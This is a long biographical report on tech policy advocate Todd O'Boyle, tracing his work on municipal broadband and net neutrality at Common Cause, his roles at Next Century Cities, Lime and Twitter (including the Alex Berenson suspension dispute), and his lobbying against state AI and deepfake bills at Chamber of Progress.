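# Todd O'Boyle's career: from Common Cause and Twitter to Chamber of Progress

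## Who is Todd O'Boyle, and what did he work for at Common Cause?

Todd O'Boyle is an American technology policy advocate. He started out as a critic of cable and telephone companies and of their lobbying. He later worked for two technology companies, and then joined a policy group that technology companies fund. His posts, in order:

- **Common Cause**, a nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. He was program director of its Media and Democracy Reform Initiative by December 2012 and still held the post around January 2015. Start and end dates unclear.
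- **Next Century Cities**, a coalition of cities that want better broadband. Exact dates unclear.
- **Lime**, which rents out electric scooters and bicycles. Exact dates unclear.
- **Twitter**, where he worked on elections and misinformation policy. Exact dates unclear.
- **Chamber of Progress**, the industry-funded policy group, where he has opposed state AI safety bills. Exact dates unclear.

O'Boyle grew up just outside Wilson, North Carolina, a city of 49,000 people about an hour's drive east of Raleigh. He received a doctorate in urban affairs and public policy from the University of Delaware in May 2012. Some of his graduate research was about the internet network that Wilson's city government built. The university paid for the original research behind much of *Carolina's Connected Community*, a report that Mitchell and O'Boyle (2012) published that December. His co-author, Christopher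 Mitchell, worked at the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a nonprofit that helps towns use their own resources well.

### Common Cause and city networks

John Gardner founded Common Cause in 1970. The group pushes for open government and less money in politics, and describes itself as nonpartisan in the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's press release *The Empire Lobbies Back* (2013). According to O'Boyle, it had 36 state chapters in 2013.

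Its Media and Democracy Reform Initiative took these concerns to the communications industry. Michael Copps, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, cable and telephone service, led the initiative. Eggerton reported in *Copps to Head Common Cause Anti-Consolidation Effort* that it set out to counter the industry's growing political and economic power, and that Common Cause worried especially about how concentrated media ownership would affect political speech.

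Much of O'Boyle's work at Common Cause concerned municipal broadband, which is internet service that a city or its public utility builds and runs. Many states had restricted it through preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides or bars the laws of a lower one. In a November 2013 podcast interview, preserved in the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Transcript*, O'Boyle gave two reasons for an anti-corruption group to work on the issue. He said that intensive lobbying by the biggest telecommunications firms had produced every one of the state restrictions. He also thought that democracy needed good, affordable connections for everyone, because voters now informed themselves and organised online.

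### How Wilson came to build Greenlight

Wilson had been quarrelling with its cable company for years. In 1989, after prices rose more than 60 percent in two years, the council set aside $4 million to study building its own cable system, but then spent the money on a reservoir. In 2001 the city offered to buy the local network from Time Warner Cable. According to city records, the company replied that it would rather have no customers than sell a system. The city next asked Time Warner Cable and Embarq, the telephone company, to help run optical fibre to homes. Both refused, saying the project would lose money, and Grant Goings, the city manager, told O'Boyle in 2011 that Time Warner Cable had "literally laughed".

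The city had reason to think it could manage alone, because it had run its own water and power utilities since 1890. It also had reason to hurry, because tobacco and manufacturing had declined and a quarter of its people lived below the poverty line. In November 2006 the council voted unanimously to borrow $28 million for a fibre network. Talks with Embarq continued for most of the next year and collapsed after the company had already put equipment in the city's operations centre. Wilson's assistant manager blamed Embarq's head office, which he thought would not share risk and reward fairly. Goings attributed the collapse to timing, since Embarq was reorganising and the city's debt payments were coming due.

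The network, called Greenlight, took its first customers in June 2008 and covered the city by January 2009, a year ahead of schedule. Mitchell and O'Boyle reported that it had more than 6,050 subscribers by late 2012. *Wilson's Greenlight Leads North Carolina in Fast Internet*, a summary they posted with the report, puts the take rate (the share of potential customers who sign up) at over 30 percent. The cheapest internet plan gave 10 megabits per second in both directions for $34.95 a month. Greenlight connected every public school in the county, and its revenues had exceeded its spending in each of the previous two fiscal years.

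The report's best-known figure is that lower prices save the community $1 million a year. O'Boyle and Mitchell took it from a 2010 article in the local newspaper. The Executive Office of the President's *Community-Based Broadband Solutions* (2015) attributes a similar figure to an independent consultant for Wilson, who compared Greenlight's prices with what Time Warner Cable's customers paid elsewhere. The saving is about $48 a year for each of the city's 21,000 households, which is believable, but the figure is an estimate made on the city's behalf.

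The evidence on Time Warner Cable's own prices is firmer. Catharine Rice, who headed a regional association of telecommunications officers and advisers, showed state legislators that the company had kept its Wilson rates unchanged in 2007 and 2008 while raising some packages around Raleigh by as much as 40 percent. Part of that freeze came before Greenlight had any customers, so the prospect of a rival may have been enough to hold prices down. The Executive Office of the President cited academic research with a similar finding, that cable companies in the 2000s were more likely to upgrade in cities where a municipal electric utility threatened to enter the market.

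O'Boyle and Mitchell were plainly on the city's side and thanked its officials for their help, but they also reported that Greenlight had cut off more than 1,000 customers for not paying by September 2010. They wrote that connecting each new customer cost over $1,000, and that growth was so quick that the city had to borrow another $4.75 million, bringing the total to $33 million.

### Whose money was at risk?

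A Time Warner Cable representative complained to the council in January 2007 that it was using taxpayers' dollars to compete with the private sector. O'Boyle and Mitchell called this false. Wilson had issued certificates of participation, which work much like bonds. The network's future revenue pays the debt, and the network is the collateral. Subscribers therefore paid for Greenlight, and subscribing was voluntary.

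That was true as long as the network covered its costs. According to a footnote in the same report, Wilson had told the state treasurer's office that if Greenlight fell short, the city could raise electricity rates by 1.4 percent, the tax rate by 5.6 cents, or both. So residents who never subscribed carried some of the risk, even though they had paid nothing by 2012.

That risk had come true elsewhere. *FCC Preemption of State Restrictions on Government-owned Broadband Networks*, a 2015 article from the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, describes several cases. Burlington, Vermont's network took $17 million from the city's cash pool without permission, and the city later paid $10.5 million to settle with Citibank over further debts. Provo, Utah, spent $40 million on a network and sold it to Google for $1. In Lafayette, Louisiana, according to the article, utility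 customers faced debts of over $150 million. The White House report presents the Lafayette network as a success, based on the utility's own projection that it would save people $90 million or more over ten years.

Wilson's network did not fail as Burlington's did. The White House reported that it had more than 7,000 subscribers by January 2015 and had made nearly $750,000 in 2013. But we can't judge how often other cities would fail from one well-run network in a city with a century of experience running utilities.

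### The 2011 law

In 2011, North Carolina's legislature passed a bill to restrict city networks, as Time Warner Cable had been asking it to do for years with help from AT&T, CenturyLink (which had absorbed Embarq) and others. The bill, H129, had "Level Playing Field" in its title, but Mitchell objected in the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Breaking Through Time Warner Cable's Misinformation in North Carolina* that it would impose many special requirements on public networks and none of them on the cable and telephone companies. Governor Beverly Perdue declined to veto it. Wilson won exemptions from some of the restrictions and kept Greenlight, but could not extend it beyond the county line, although towns on the other side had asked for service. O'Boyle and Mitchell thought the law effectively banned cities without a network from building one.

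In January 2013, O'Boyle and Mitchell published *The Empire Lobbies Back*, a report devoted to the lobbying campaign. They argued that the companies could come back every year and needed to win only once, because they would then have the power to stop any bill that would undo the result.

How much money did it take? The answers differ because they measure different things. O'Boyle later wrote that the industry gave friendly legislators over $90,000 in 2011. Free Press (2013), a media reform group, drew on the second report for its statement that the companies had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars lobbying the state. The announcement of that report spoke of millions. The most detailed figures come from the National Institute on Money in State Politics, a research group that tracks political donations, and the Institute for Local Self-Reliance republished them:

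| Who received telecommunications donations | Average or total |
|---|---|
| The bill's four main sponsors | $9,438 each |
| Legislators who did not sponsor it | $3,658 each |
| Those who voted yes | 76 percent more, on average, than those who voted no |
| Thom Tillis, House speaker from 2011, in 2010–2011 | $37,000 |
| Tillis in 2006–2008 | $4,250 |

Tillis had no opponent in the 2010 election, so his $37,000 is hard to explain as help with a difficult race. But companies give to whoever holds power, and he had just become speaker, so the donations may have followed his rise without changing his vote. Government Technology's *Did Money Influence North Carolina Broadband Bill* reported that experts offered another explanation, a shift in the legislature's political ideology. The figures fit O'Boyle's account of a bought law, but they would also fit a legislature that already disliked public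 enterprise and received donations from companies that agreed with it.

### Asking Washington to overrule the state

In January 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington threw out most of the FCC's net neutrality rules, but the same ruling gave opponents of the state laws a possible way to challenge them. Section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires the FCC to encourage the spread of advanced networks, including by promoting local competition and removing barriers to investment. The judges accepted that this section gives the FCC actual power rather than just stating a goal.

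Two months later Common Cause and Public Knowledge, another advocacy group, asked the FCC to use it. O'Boyle is the only person from Common Cause named on their filing, *Comments of Public Knowledge and Common Cause* (Bergmayer, Feld and colleagues, 2014). In it, the groups explicitly ask the FCC to preempt state laws that limit local governments' freedom to provide broadband. They argue that state limits on city networks are barriers to investment and competition, that Section 706 directs the FCC to remove such barriers, and that the FCC may therefore override the limits.

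One obstacle was *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), in which the Supreme Court had refused to override a Missouri ban on city telecommunications services. Bergmayer and colleagues replied that the case concerned a different provision, Section 253, and had settled only whether that provision forced the FCC to act. They argued that Section 706 was a positive command. Although they wanted the FCC to use Section 706, elsewhere in the filing they worried that the court's reading of it was too broad, since it might let the agency regulate online decency or order copyright filtering. They asked the FCC to spell out the limits.

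In July 2014 Wilson and Chattanooga, Tennessee, which had its own fibre network and restrictive state law, petitioned the FCC to set the laws aside. Common Cause joined comments supporting the petitions, as MediaPost reported in *Advocacy Groups Ask FCC To Nix Laws Limiting Muni*. In *Better broadband for us all*, an opinion piece in The Hill that appears to date from about January 2015, O'Boyle wrote that granting the petitions would bring competition to places with a single provider and push prices down. He had earlier said, in Common Cause's *New Report Spotlights Benefits of Municipal Broadband*, that state laws "should facilitate rather than frustrate" municipal networks.

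O'Boyle opposed states preempting cities, but he asked the federal government to preempt those states. Both times, he wanted to let cities decide for themselves, and he did not defend or attack preemption as a general principle in either case.

The National Conference of State Legislatures told the FCC that cities are "creatures of the state" and that a ruling for the petitioners would alter the country's idea of federalism, according to Roll Call's *Cities Ask FCC to Fight Restrictive Broadband Laws* (2014). *Municipal Broadband Networks*, a letter to the FCC from the National Governors Association, argued that states have an interest in how towns make large, risky investments because states are ultimately responsible for their towns' finances. The letter added that neither state had stopped the two cities from serving people within the city limits, and that voters who disliked the laws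 could change their legislators.

The White House sided with the cities in January 2015. President Obama formally opposed the state restrictions, and his administration wrote to the FCC to urge action. The White House report used Wilson as a case study, and the note on sources lists Mitchell and O'Boyle's first report before all others. Common Cause, in *FCC Sending Encouraging Signs on Community Broadband*, described the cited work as about the industry's attempts to stifle the network, which sounds more like their second report.

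On 26 February 2015 the FCC voted 3–2 to preempt, granting Chattanooga's petition in full and Wilson's in part, according to the FCC's record of the order. The majority tried to avoid conflict with the *Nixon* case by leaving alone a state's power to ban city networks outright. It claimed authority only where a state had let its cities into the business and then restricted them. Ajit Pai, who dissented, called that distinction artificial because any condition works as a ban on a city that can't meet it.

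The Federalist Society article predicted that the order would be overturned because Congress must speak with unmistakable clarity before a federal agency may come between a state and its own cities, a long-standing rule, and Section 706 does not mention preemption. The article also warned that a preempted state could no longer take a city out of the business if the city's network got into trouble. In August 2016 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed the FCC for the reason the article had given, finding that Section 706 fell far short of the required clear statement. The court ruled on the FCC's authority, not on whether city networks are a good idea.

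Speaking for Common Cause that day, Copps said in its *Statement on Municipal Broadband Decision by Sixth District* that if the FCC could not set the laws aside, the people must do so state by state. The decision affected Wilson immediately. According to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, state law now required the city to disconnect its customers in Pinetops, a small town across the county line.

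### Net neutrality, political advertising and media ownership

The November 2013 interview shows that much of O'Boyle's other work concerned net neutrality, the rule that internet providers may not block, slow or charge extra for particular sites and services. The FCC had adopted a version in 2010, and Verizon was challenging it in court. O'Boyle already thought the rules were too weak. He was most disturbed by Verizon's claim to editorial control over what passed through its network, which he took to mean that it had a right to censor users.

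Common Cause responded with a comic, *Big Deal, Big Money*, made with the illustrated journalism magazine *Symbolia*, about Verizon's spending on lobbying and campaign contributions over several years. O'Boyle recalled the total as about $53 million and called it a minimum because it would not include anonymous political spending. The comic left out the legal detail and focused on what users stood to lose. It spent about a day on the front page of Reddit, which he said nobody had expected.

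The March 2014 filing set out the legal detail. It urged the FCC to examine putting internet access under Title II of the Communications Act, which governs telephone companies as common carriers that must serve everyone on fair terms. It disputed Verizon's free-speech argument, arguing that a broadband provider delivers what the customer asks for, unlike a newspaper, which chooses what it prints, so nobody takes the content for the provider's own speech. The filing also pressed the FCC to look at data caps. Comcast had exempted its own video service from the monthly limits that counted against its competitors' services. The FCC adopted strong net neutrality rules on the same day as its preemption order, and Copps said in a Common Cause statement that the agency had never served the public interest better.

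O'Boyle said that beyond Wilson too, telecommunications companies were restricting municipal broadband through state legislatures, using model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). ALEC brings state lawmakers together with corporate representatives and circulates model bills, which are draft laws that an interest group writes for legislators in many states to introduce. O'Boyle said ALEC's bills generally favoured industry over consumers, and Common Cause had made ALEC one of its main targets.

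He also wanted the FCC to make broadcasters reveal who pays for political advertisements. He gave the example of an advertisement from "Citizens For Motherhood and Apple Pie", whose real backers viewers cannot identify. He argued that Congress had given the FCC power over sponsorship identification in the 1930s and kept it through every later revision of the law, now as Section 317, so a simple vote could bring disclosure in time for the 2014 elections. Senator Ted Cruz had held up the confirmation of the new FCC chairman, Tom Wheeler, arguing that the agency should not enact by regulation the Disclose Act, a transparency bill that had stalled in Congress. O'Boyle replied that the bill contained several other provisions, while Section 317 was already law and dealt only with identifying sponsors. He added that eight of the nine Supreme Court justices had accepted disclosure even in *Citizens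 United*, the decision that freed corporations to spend on elections, which he called odious.

When Mitchell asked what else the new FCC should do, O'Boyle began with media ownership. He said a few large companies had bought too many outlets, which had reduced local coverage and diversity and left the press less able to hold the powerful to account. He wanted the agency to stop further consolidation and then start reversing it. He mentioned one small hopeful sign, that the FCC had begun moving ahead with licences for low-power FM radio stations.

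## What did he do at Next Century Cities, Lime and Twitter?

O'Boyle next became deputy director of Next Century Cities, a membership organisation of more than 150 mayors and city leaders. For a time he also remained program director at Common Cause. A biographical note on one of his articles, included in Benton Foundation's *Todd O'Boyle*, lists both jobs. The note on what seems to be a later article mentions only Next Century Cities, so he had probably left Common Cause by then.

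### Next Century Cities

O'Boyle called the group "solutions agnostic", meaning that it helped each city find the kind of broadband that suited it. Some members built their own networks, some worked with private providers, and some did both. At Common Cause, he had mostly defended cities that wanted to build their own.

Members kept asking whether a city that was planning to lay fibre should wait, because mobile companies were promising ever faster wireless service. O'Boyle replied in an article that it shouldn't. He thought that fibre mattered as much as ever and that cities should welcome advanced wireless service alongside it, but that mobile service would give people a real choice of provider only if policymakers promoted its deployment. There is also an engineering reason to want both, since wireless antennas usually depend on fibre to carry their traffic to the rest of the network.

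The Benton Foundation, a nonprofit that works on access to communications, also lists under his name an announcement of the group's 2017 policy agenda. The agenda covered the powers of local government, service for low-income households, and some narrower problems that can keep a new provider out of a city:

- **Apartment buildings.** A landlord's arrangement with one provider can leave tenants without a choice.
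- **Small cells.** These are short-range antennas that mobile companies fix to lampposts and utility poles, many of which belong to cities.
- **One Touch Make Ready.** Before a new company can hang cable on a utility pole, someone has to move the wires already there. If every existing company sends its own crew, this can take months. Under a one-touch rule, a single crew moves everything in one visit.

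For each of these, the group recommended policies and gave examples of what cities had done. It also set out principles for spending public money on networks, because Congress and several states were then considering such spending. The one-touch rule mainly helps new providers compete with established cable and telephone companies, so O'Boyle's organisation was still promoting the competition he had wanted in Wilson.

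He also wrote about the Charles Benton Next Generation Engagement Award, which Next Century Cities ran with support from the Democracy Fund and the Benton Foundation. O'Boyle argued that cities had plenty of good ideas for using technology to become more livable and bring more people online, but that many never got started for lack of money. The judges chose Austin, Raleigh and Louisville as finalists. Each city received a seed grant and help from the group's staff in getting its program running. The Benton Foundation published the article and its director was one of the judges, so the article is better read as an announcement than as evidence that the programs worked.

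### Lime

O'Boyle then moved from nonprofits to industry, joining the scooter company Lime as a founding member of its government relations team. He oversaw state and local political engagement throughout the Southeast, according to *Todd O'Boyle*, a biography from his later employer, Chamber of Progress.

A scooter company needs government relations staff because it does business on streets and pavements it doesn't own. A city can ban the scooters, limit their number, charge for permits, or give the permits to a competitor, and state legislatures can set their own rules. The staff try to get permission on terms acceptable to the company, then deal with complaints afterwards. Urbanism Next's *Katie Stevens*, a biography of O'Boyle's counterpart for the western states, says she works with cities, elected officials and community organisations "in support of shared mobility". Stevens previously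 did similar work for eBay.

*Scooter Companies Convene Advisory Groups to Promote Safety* (Fink, 2019) quoted a report that Lime had set up a board of outside experts to help decide which regulations to advocate for and to smooth its "sometimes-bumpy relationships with cities".

Around 2017, O'Boyle worked at Next Century Cities, whose members were city governments. He later worked at Lime, which needed cities' permission to operate. His experience with city halls was probably a large part of his value to the company, but it is unclear which cities he dealt with there or what he asked them for. His exact dates at Lime are also unclear, but he worked there before joining Twitter, where he was employed by July 2021.

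### His job at Twitter

Two biographies describe O'Boyle's work at Twitter differently. *Todd O’Boyle*, from the nonprofit Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), dates from his time at the company and calls him a senior manager of public policy who "leads elections, COVID and misinformation policy" for the US public policy team. The later Chamber of Progress biography says he directed "competition, information integrity, and elections". It omits COVID and adds competition, which usually means antitrust policy. "Information integrity" is a common and gentler name for work on misinformation. His duties may have changed after FOSI posted its version, or he may have described the same job differently to suit a new employer.

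O'Boyle belonged to Twitter's public policy team, which mainly dealt with people outside the company, so descriptions such as "leads misinformation policy" should not be taken to mean that he decided which posts broke the rules. The Hans India's *Twitter layoffs Public Policy team members* describes the team's work as engaging with lawmakers and civil society on free expression, privacy and online security. Michigan Public (2022) reported that a separate division under Yoel Roth, called safety and integrity, monitored tweets for violence, hate and other banned material.

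Lauren Culbertson Grieco, who began leading Twitter's public policy for the US and Canada in 2020, described the work in *Lessons from Twitter's Takeover*, an interview on the podcast Tech'ed Up. Much of it was preparing for congressional hearings, and she did 18 of them while at the company. She also worked on Section 230, the law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Before leading the team, she was Twitter's contact with the Trump White House and handled both policy questions and problems with officials' accounts.

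The two kinds of staff did work together. According to Culbertson Grieco, when a foreign government made a difficult demand, Twitter brought in people from public policy, trust and safety (the industry's usual name for content moderation staff), legal and compliance. She gave the example of Turkey, which asked the company to remove someone it called a terrorist. She thought Twitter had ended up hiding the account inside Turkey and leaving it visible everywhere else. The Hans India adds that the policy team handled requests from authorities and civil rights groups. So a policy manager could affect what happened to a post by passing on a complaint or arguing for one outcome, even though other staff enforced the rules.

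O'Boyle's public statements from these years are hard to find. FOSI holds events on online safety and may have posted his biography for one of them, but it's unclear whether he spoke there or what he said. Without such statements, we can't tell which of Twitter's rules he defended in public or whether he agreed with them. Part of his private correspondence did become public because of a lawsuit.

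### The Berenson ban

Alex Berenson, a former *New York Times* reporter, became one of the best-known critics of the COVID vaccines. Twitter permanently suspended him on 28 August 2021. He sued the company that December, and in 2023 he sued the Biden administration and senior figures at Pfizer, alleging that they had pressed Twitter to silence him. Twitter gave him internal documents during the first case and more after Elon Musk bought the company.

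DiResta (2026), in *Settlements-as-Spin*, reviewed the evidence as the judge in the second case had summarised it. At a briefing in April 2021, White House officials asked Twitter why it hadn't removed Berenson. Twitter answered that he had not broken its rules, and took no action against his account.

According to Berenson, O'Boyle was the White House's contact at Twitter, and on 18 July that year Andy Slavitt, who had been an adviser on Biden's COVID response, introduced him to Scott Gottlieb. Gottlieb had run the Food and Drug Administration under Trump and was now on Pfizer's board. In August O'Boyle emailed his boss that he had just been in touch with the White House, Slavitt and Gottlieb. In *We have filed our responses to the defense motions to dismiss*, Berenson quotes him as saying that this was part of an effort "to keep the target off our back".

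Gottlieb used the connection to complain about tweets. Drawing on documents that Berenson published, Nightingale recounts in *Twitter was pressured by Pfizer to suppress posts questioning Covid vax efficacy* that Gottlieb emailed O'Boyle on 27 August about a tweet by Brett Giroir, another former health official. Gottlieb also complained about Berenson. DiResta writes that he sent "Twitter's lobbyist", whom she doesn't name, a report about one of Berenson's tweets, and that this tweet apparently became the fifth strike against the account. The morning after the ban, senior Twitter executives were saying that it shouldn't have happened. The company reinstated Berenson in July 2022, before Musk bought it.

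Berenson draws a much stronger conclusion. In 2025 he told a Senate committee that the lobbyist who dealt with the White House had gone around Twitter's top executives "to orchestrate my ban". He did not name the lobbyist in his written testimony, but he quoted the email that he attributes elsewhere to O'Boyle. He added the bracketed words when he quoted O'Boyle's hope of keeping "the [White House] target" off Twitter's back. His addition is plausible, given whom O'Boyle had just contacted.

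The email is good evidence that O'Boyle saw an angry White House as a danger to Twitter and thought it was his job to reduce that danger. Most corporate lobbyists would say the same of their own work. The email is consistent with Berenson's account, in which O'Boyle sacrificed him to please the administration. It is also consistent with O'Boyle keeping important critics informed and passing their complaints to colleagues, who then made a decision that their own bosses thought was wrong. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know who counted the fifth strike and what O'Boyle said to them. O'Boyle does not appear to have given his own account in public.

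The courts did not settle the question. In 2025 the judge dismissed the claims against the private defendants, in part because unvaccinated people are not a protected class under the law Berenson had used. She later dismissed the claims against the federal officials because they had left office and she could not grant a remedy. DiResta stresses that no court found the government had censored Berenson. She is a firm critic of the idea that the government ran a censorship scheme, but concedes that he has better evidence of pressure than the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the best-known case of this kind, and thinks he should have kept his account.

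In May 2026 the Trump administration paid Berenson $150,000 to settle his case. California Insider's *US government settles with former NYT reporter in censorship case* quotes the agreement as saying the government "did in fact violate the First Amendment". DiResta points out that the agreement also disclaims any admission of liability and takes its language about censorship from a Trump executive order, which the Justice Department says the settlement implements. The administration had already accused its predecessor of censorship and had little reason to contest the case, so the payment is almost no evidence of what O'Boyle did.

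### Did he leave before or after Musk arrived?

Musk took over Twitter in late October 2022, and about a week later the company laid off around half of its staff. Culbertson Grieco remembered that managers did not know who would be on the final list, and that she called her team members to ask, "Did you make it?" More cuts followed on 21 December. A source told Reuters that half of the 30 people still on the public policy team lost their jobs that day, according to Cyprus Mail's *Twitter's top global policy official departs as layoffs continue* (2022).

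It is unclear whether O'Boyle was among those laid off or had already left. When Berenson published his documents in January 2023, Nightingale found that O'Boyle's LinkedIn profile still listed him as a senior manager of public policy at Twitter. This is the only evidence that he stayed past the takeover, and it is weak, because people who have just lost a job often take a while to update their profiles.

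## What is Chamber of Progress, and how did AI become a main part of his job there?

Chamber of Progress is an industry group that companies pay to argue for policies affecting their business. It describes itself as center-left and aims its arguments mostly at Democrats. Its founder, Adam Kovacevich, launched it on 29 March 2021, two months after Joe Biden became president. According to Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021), he planned to work on income inequality, the social safety net and climate change as well as the industry's usual concerns, such as competition law and Section 230.

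Kovacevich had spent 12 years at Google. He was its seventh hire in Washington and ran its strategy during the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust investigation of 2011–2013, according to *Adam Kovacevich*, a biography from the technology think tank ITIF. Before Google, he was a spokesman for Democrats in Congress, including Senator Joe Lieberman. After Google, he ran government relations for Lime in North America and Asia-Pacific. O'Boyle was on Lime's government relations team, so he had probably worked for Kovacevich before.

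### Who pays for it?

The group calls its funders "corporate partners". The original 13 were Amazon, Automattic, Doordash, Facebook, Getaround, Google, Instacart, Lime, Twitter, Uber, Waymo, Wing and Zillow. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles political organisations, also lists Grubhub. Other companies may have joined or left since. O'Boyle worked for two of the original 13, Lime and Twitter.

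Kovacevich told Axios that the partners would not sit on the board or vote on policies, and that this made his group different from others in Washington. National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress*, which carries the group's description of itself, adds that partners have no veto and that the group keeps to its principles when they disagree. The first board included people close to the industry, such as Marvin Ammori, who had been a legal adviser to Google and Apple.

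Chamber of Progress drew criticism from the start. The Washington Times (2021) reported that opponents of big technology companies on the left and right saw the group as more of the same lobbying. Mother Jones (2021) wrote that it appeared to be supporting parts of the Democratic agenda to fend off regulation. Henry Burke similarly wrote in Revolving Door Project's *Silicon Valley's Not-So Subtle Influence Peddler Wants Attention* (2024) that the group had a "progressive facade". His article is openly mocking and mostly about Kovacevich, and it gives no example of a partner dictating a position.

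But a company without a vote can still have influence, because it can stop paying. The group's letters to lawmakers are better evidence, and Chamber of Progress' *Other Resources* lists dozens of them from 2021 and 2022. The group asked cities to end caps on food delivery fees, which Doordash and Uber opposed. It asked San Francisco not to ban shared bicycles and scooters, which Lime rents out. It also supported car sharing, which Getaround offers, and driverless cars, which Waymo makes. A few letters had no obvious benefit for any partner, such as one supporting a housing bill in Connecticut. Judging by the titles, none of the listed letters plainly supports something that would cost a founding partner money. The group may believe everything it argues, since it could recruit companies that already agreed with it. Lawmakers should still expect it to take its funders' side when a bill threatens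 their business.

### O'Boyle's job

O'Boyle probably joined Chamber of Progress in 2023 or very early in 2024. His LinkedIn profile still listed Twitter as his employer in January 2023. By 11 March 2024 he was Senior Director, Technology Policy, the title under his signature on Chamber of Progress' *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024), a letter against California's bill to impose safety duties on developers of frontier models. In the group's staff biography from that spring, he has the same title and "leads technology policy".

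His later titles are also unclear. The group's Bluesky account, Chamber of Progress (2025), mentioned that he had joined a panel on Poland's January to June 2025 EU presidency. That September, it announced that K.J. Bagchi was returning as Vice President of U.S. Policy and Government Relations. It's unclear whether Bagchi took over any of O'Boyle's duties, or whether O'Boyle still worked there in late 2026.

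AI was a small subject for Chamber of Progress at first. None of the letters it listed from 2021 and 2022 has AI in its title, although a few opposed what it called "anti-algorithm" bills in Minnesota and California. Legislators began writing bills about systems like ChatGPT soon after it came out in November 2022. By December 2023 the group was lobbying Congress on AI, and four of ten news items it posted around May 2024 were about AI policy. O'Boyle had arrived during this shift and led technology policy for a group that Google, Amazon and Facebook had helped fund from the start, so AI was bound to take up much of his time.

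He shared the subject with several colleagues:

| Date | Subject | Who spoke for the group |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Federal bill on Section 230 and AI | The group, in a coalition letter |
| March 2024 | SB 1047, California | Todd O'Boyle |
| April 2024 | Election deepfakes, California | Todd O'Boyle, with other industry groups |
| May 2024 | AI discrimination, Colorado | Kouri Marshall |
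| August 2024 | AI in political advertisements, California | Robert Singleton |
| November 2024 | Federal bill on AI training records | Adam Eisgrau |
| March 2025 | AI discrimination, Maryland | Brianna January |

Only two of these carry O'Boyle's name. The others are the group's positions, and it is unclear how much he had to do with them. But some of the wording is the same. O'Boyle wrote in his March 2024 letter that "Chamber of Progress supports thoughtful regulation that addresses specific harms." January used exactly the same sentence a year later in Chamber of Progress' *Oppose HB 1331 Developers and Deployers of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). Both began the next sentence with "Unfortunately" and the bill number.

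That idea explains most of what the group has said about AI. The group wants the law to punish whoever causes a harm and not to regulate the technology itself. In practice, this usually puts responsibility on someone other than the companies that build the AI or host its output.

### Election deepfakes

California's AB 2655 dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) of candidates and officials. The April 2024 version required large online platforms to detect these deepfakes with the best available tools and to block or label them during set periods around an election, according to the California Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 2655* (2024).

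O'Boyle signed CCIA's *Joint Comment Letter CA AB 2655 Oppose* (2024) that month for Chamber of Progress, alongside two other industry groups, CCIA and NetChoice. The signatories pointed to another law that makes the sponsors of deceptive content liable, but not companies that merely carry it, unless they remove a disclosure statement. According to a summary by SIIA, a software industry association, the coalition also argued that platforms can't reliably identify manipulated content, so they would block legitimate political speech to be safe. It also objected that the bill left out smaller platforms, where the same fakes could spread.

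Assemblymember Marc Berman, who wrote the bill, replied that it was narrow because it applied only close to an election. A Sacramento Bee article that he posted on his website, *A California bill would ban deepfakes that could swing the election* (2024), gave examples of the damage deepfakes can do, including a fake sexual video of Cara Hunter, a candidate for the Northern Ireland Assembly, that went viral in 2022. She won her race but called the experience the most horrific and stressful time of her life.

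The legislature passed the bill on 28 August 2024. By then, it required platforms to remove deceptive fakes after receiving a complaint, according to *Bill to Shield Elections from Deceptive Online Deepfakes Passes Legislature* (2024), from Assemblymember Berman's office. That partly answered the objection about detection, because a platform could wait for somebody to report a fake. The platform would still have to decide quickly whether the complaint was right.

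CCIA's *Veto Request Letter CA AB 2655* (2024) focused on this problem. It compared the bill with California's law on child sexual abuse material, which gives platforms up to 30 days for a final decision on a user's report. AB 2655 had a similarly short timetable and let people sue before anyone could appeal the platform's decision, so CCIA expected platforms to take down accurate election information too. The comparison is fair and, if anything, understates the difficulty, because platforms can check abuse images against databases of known ones but have no such database for new political fakes.

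Governor Newsom signed the bill anyway. The satirical website *The Babylon Bee* was among those who sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck the law down because it conflicted with Section 230. The ruling was close to O'Boyle's argument that the law should target the people who make the fakes, but it did not settle whether platforms can recognise fakes.

Chamber of Progress supported a different California bill, AB 2355, which required political advertisements to disclose AI-made media. In Chamber of Progress (2024), Singleton said the bill had "the makings of model AI legislation". Newsom signed this bill too. It made the campaigns and committees that produce the advertisements responsible for disclosure, and put very little burden on the platforms.

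### Who is liable for what a chatbot writes?

Section 230, a law from 1996, covers what users post. A chatbot composes its own sentences, but in response to a user's request, and the law was written long before anyone had to decide which of those facts mattered more.

In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed Section 230's protection from claims based on generative AI, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office. That December, Chamber of Progress signed a letter against the bill, which TechFreedom organised and announced in *Eliminating Section 230 for AI Puts All User-Generated Content at Risk*. Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) reports that the American Civil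 Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also signed, so the opposition extended beyond industry. The signatories said the bill would threaten free expression and content moderation.

Jess Miers, a lawyer at Chamber of Progress, went further and argued that Section 230 should cover generative AI. According to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, she reasoned that the output depends "entirely" on what the user asks for, so the user should be liable. She conceded that this would be hard to prove in court. Her argument works well when a user tells a chatbot to write a libel about a neighbour, but badly when the user asks an innocent question about the neighbour and gets an invented criminal record in reply, because nothing in the question suggested a crime.

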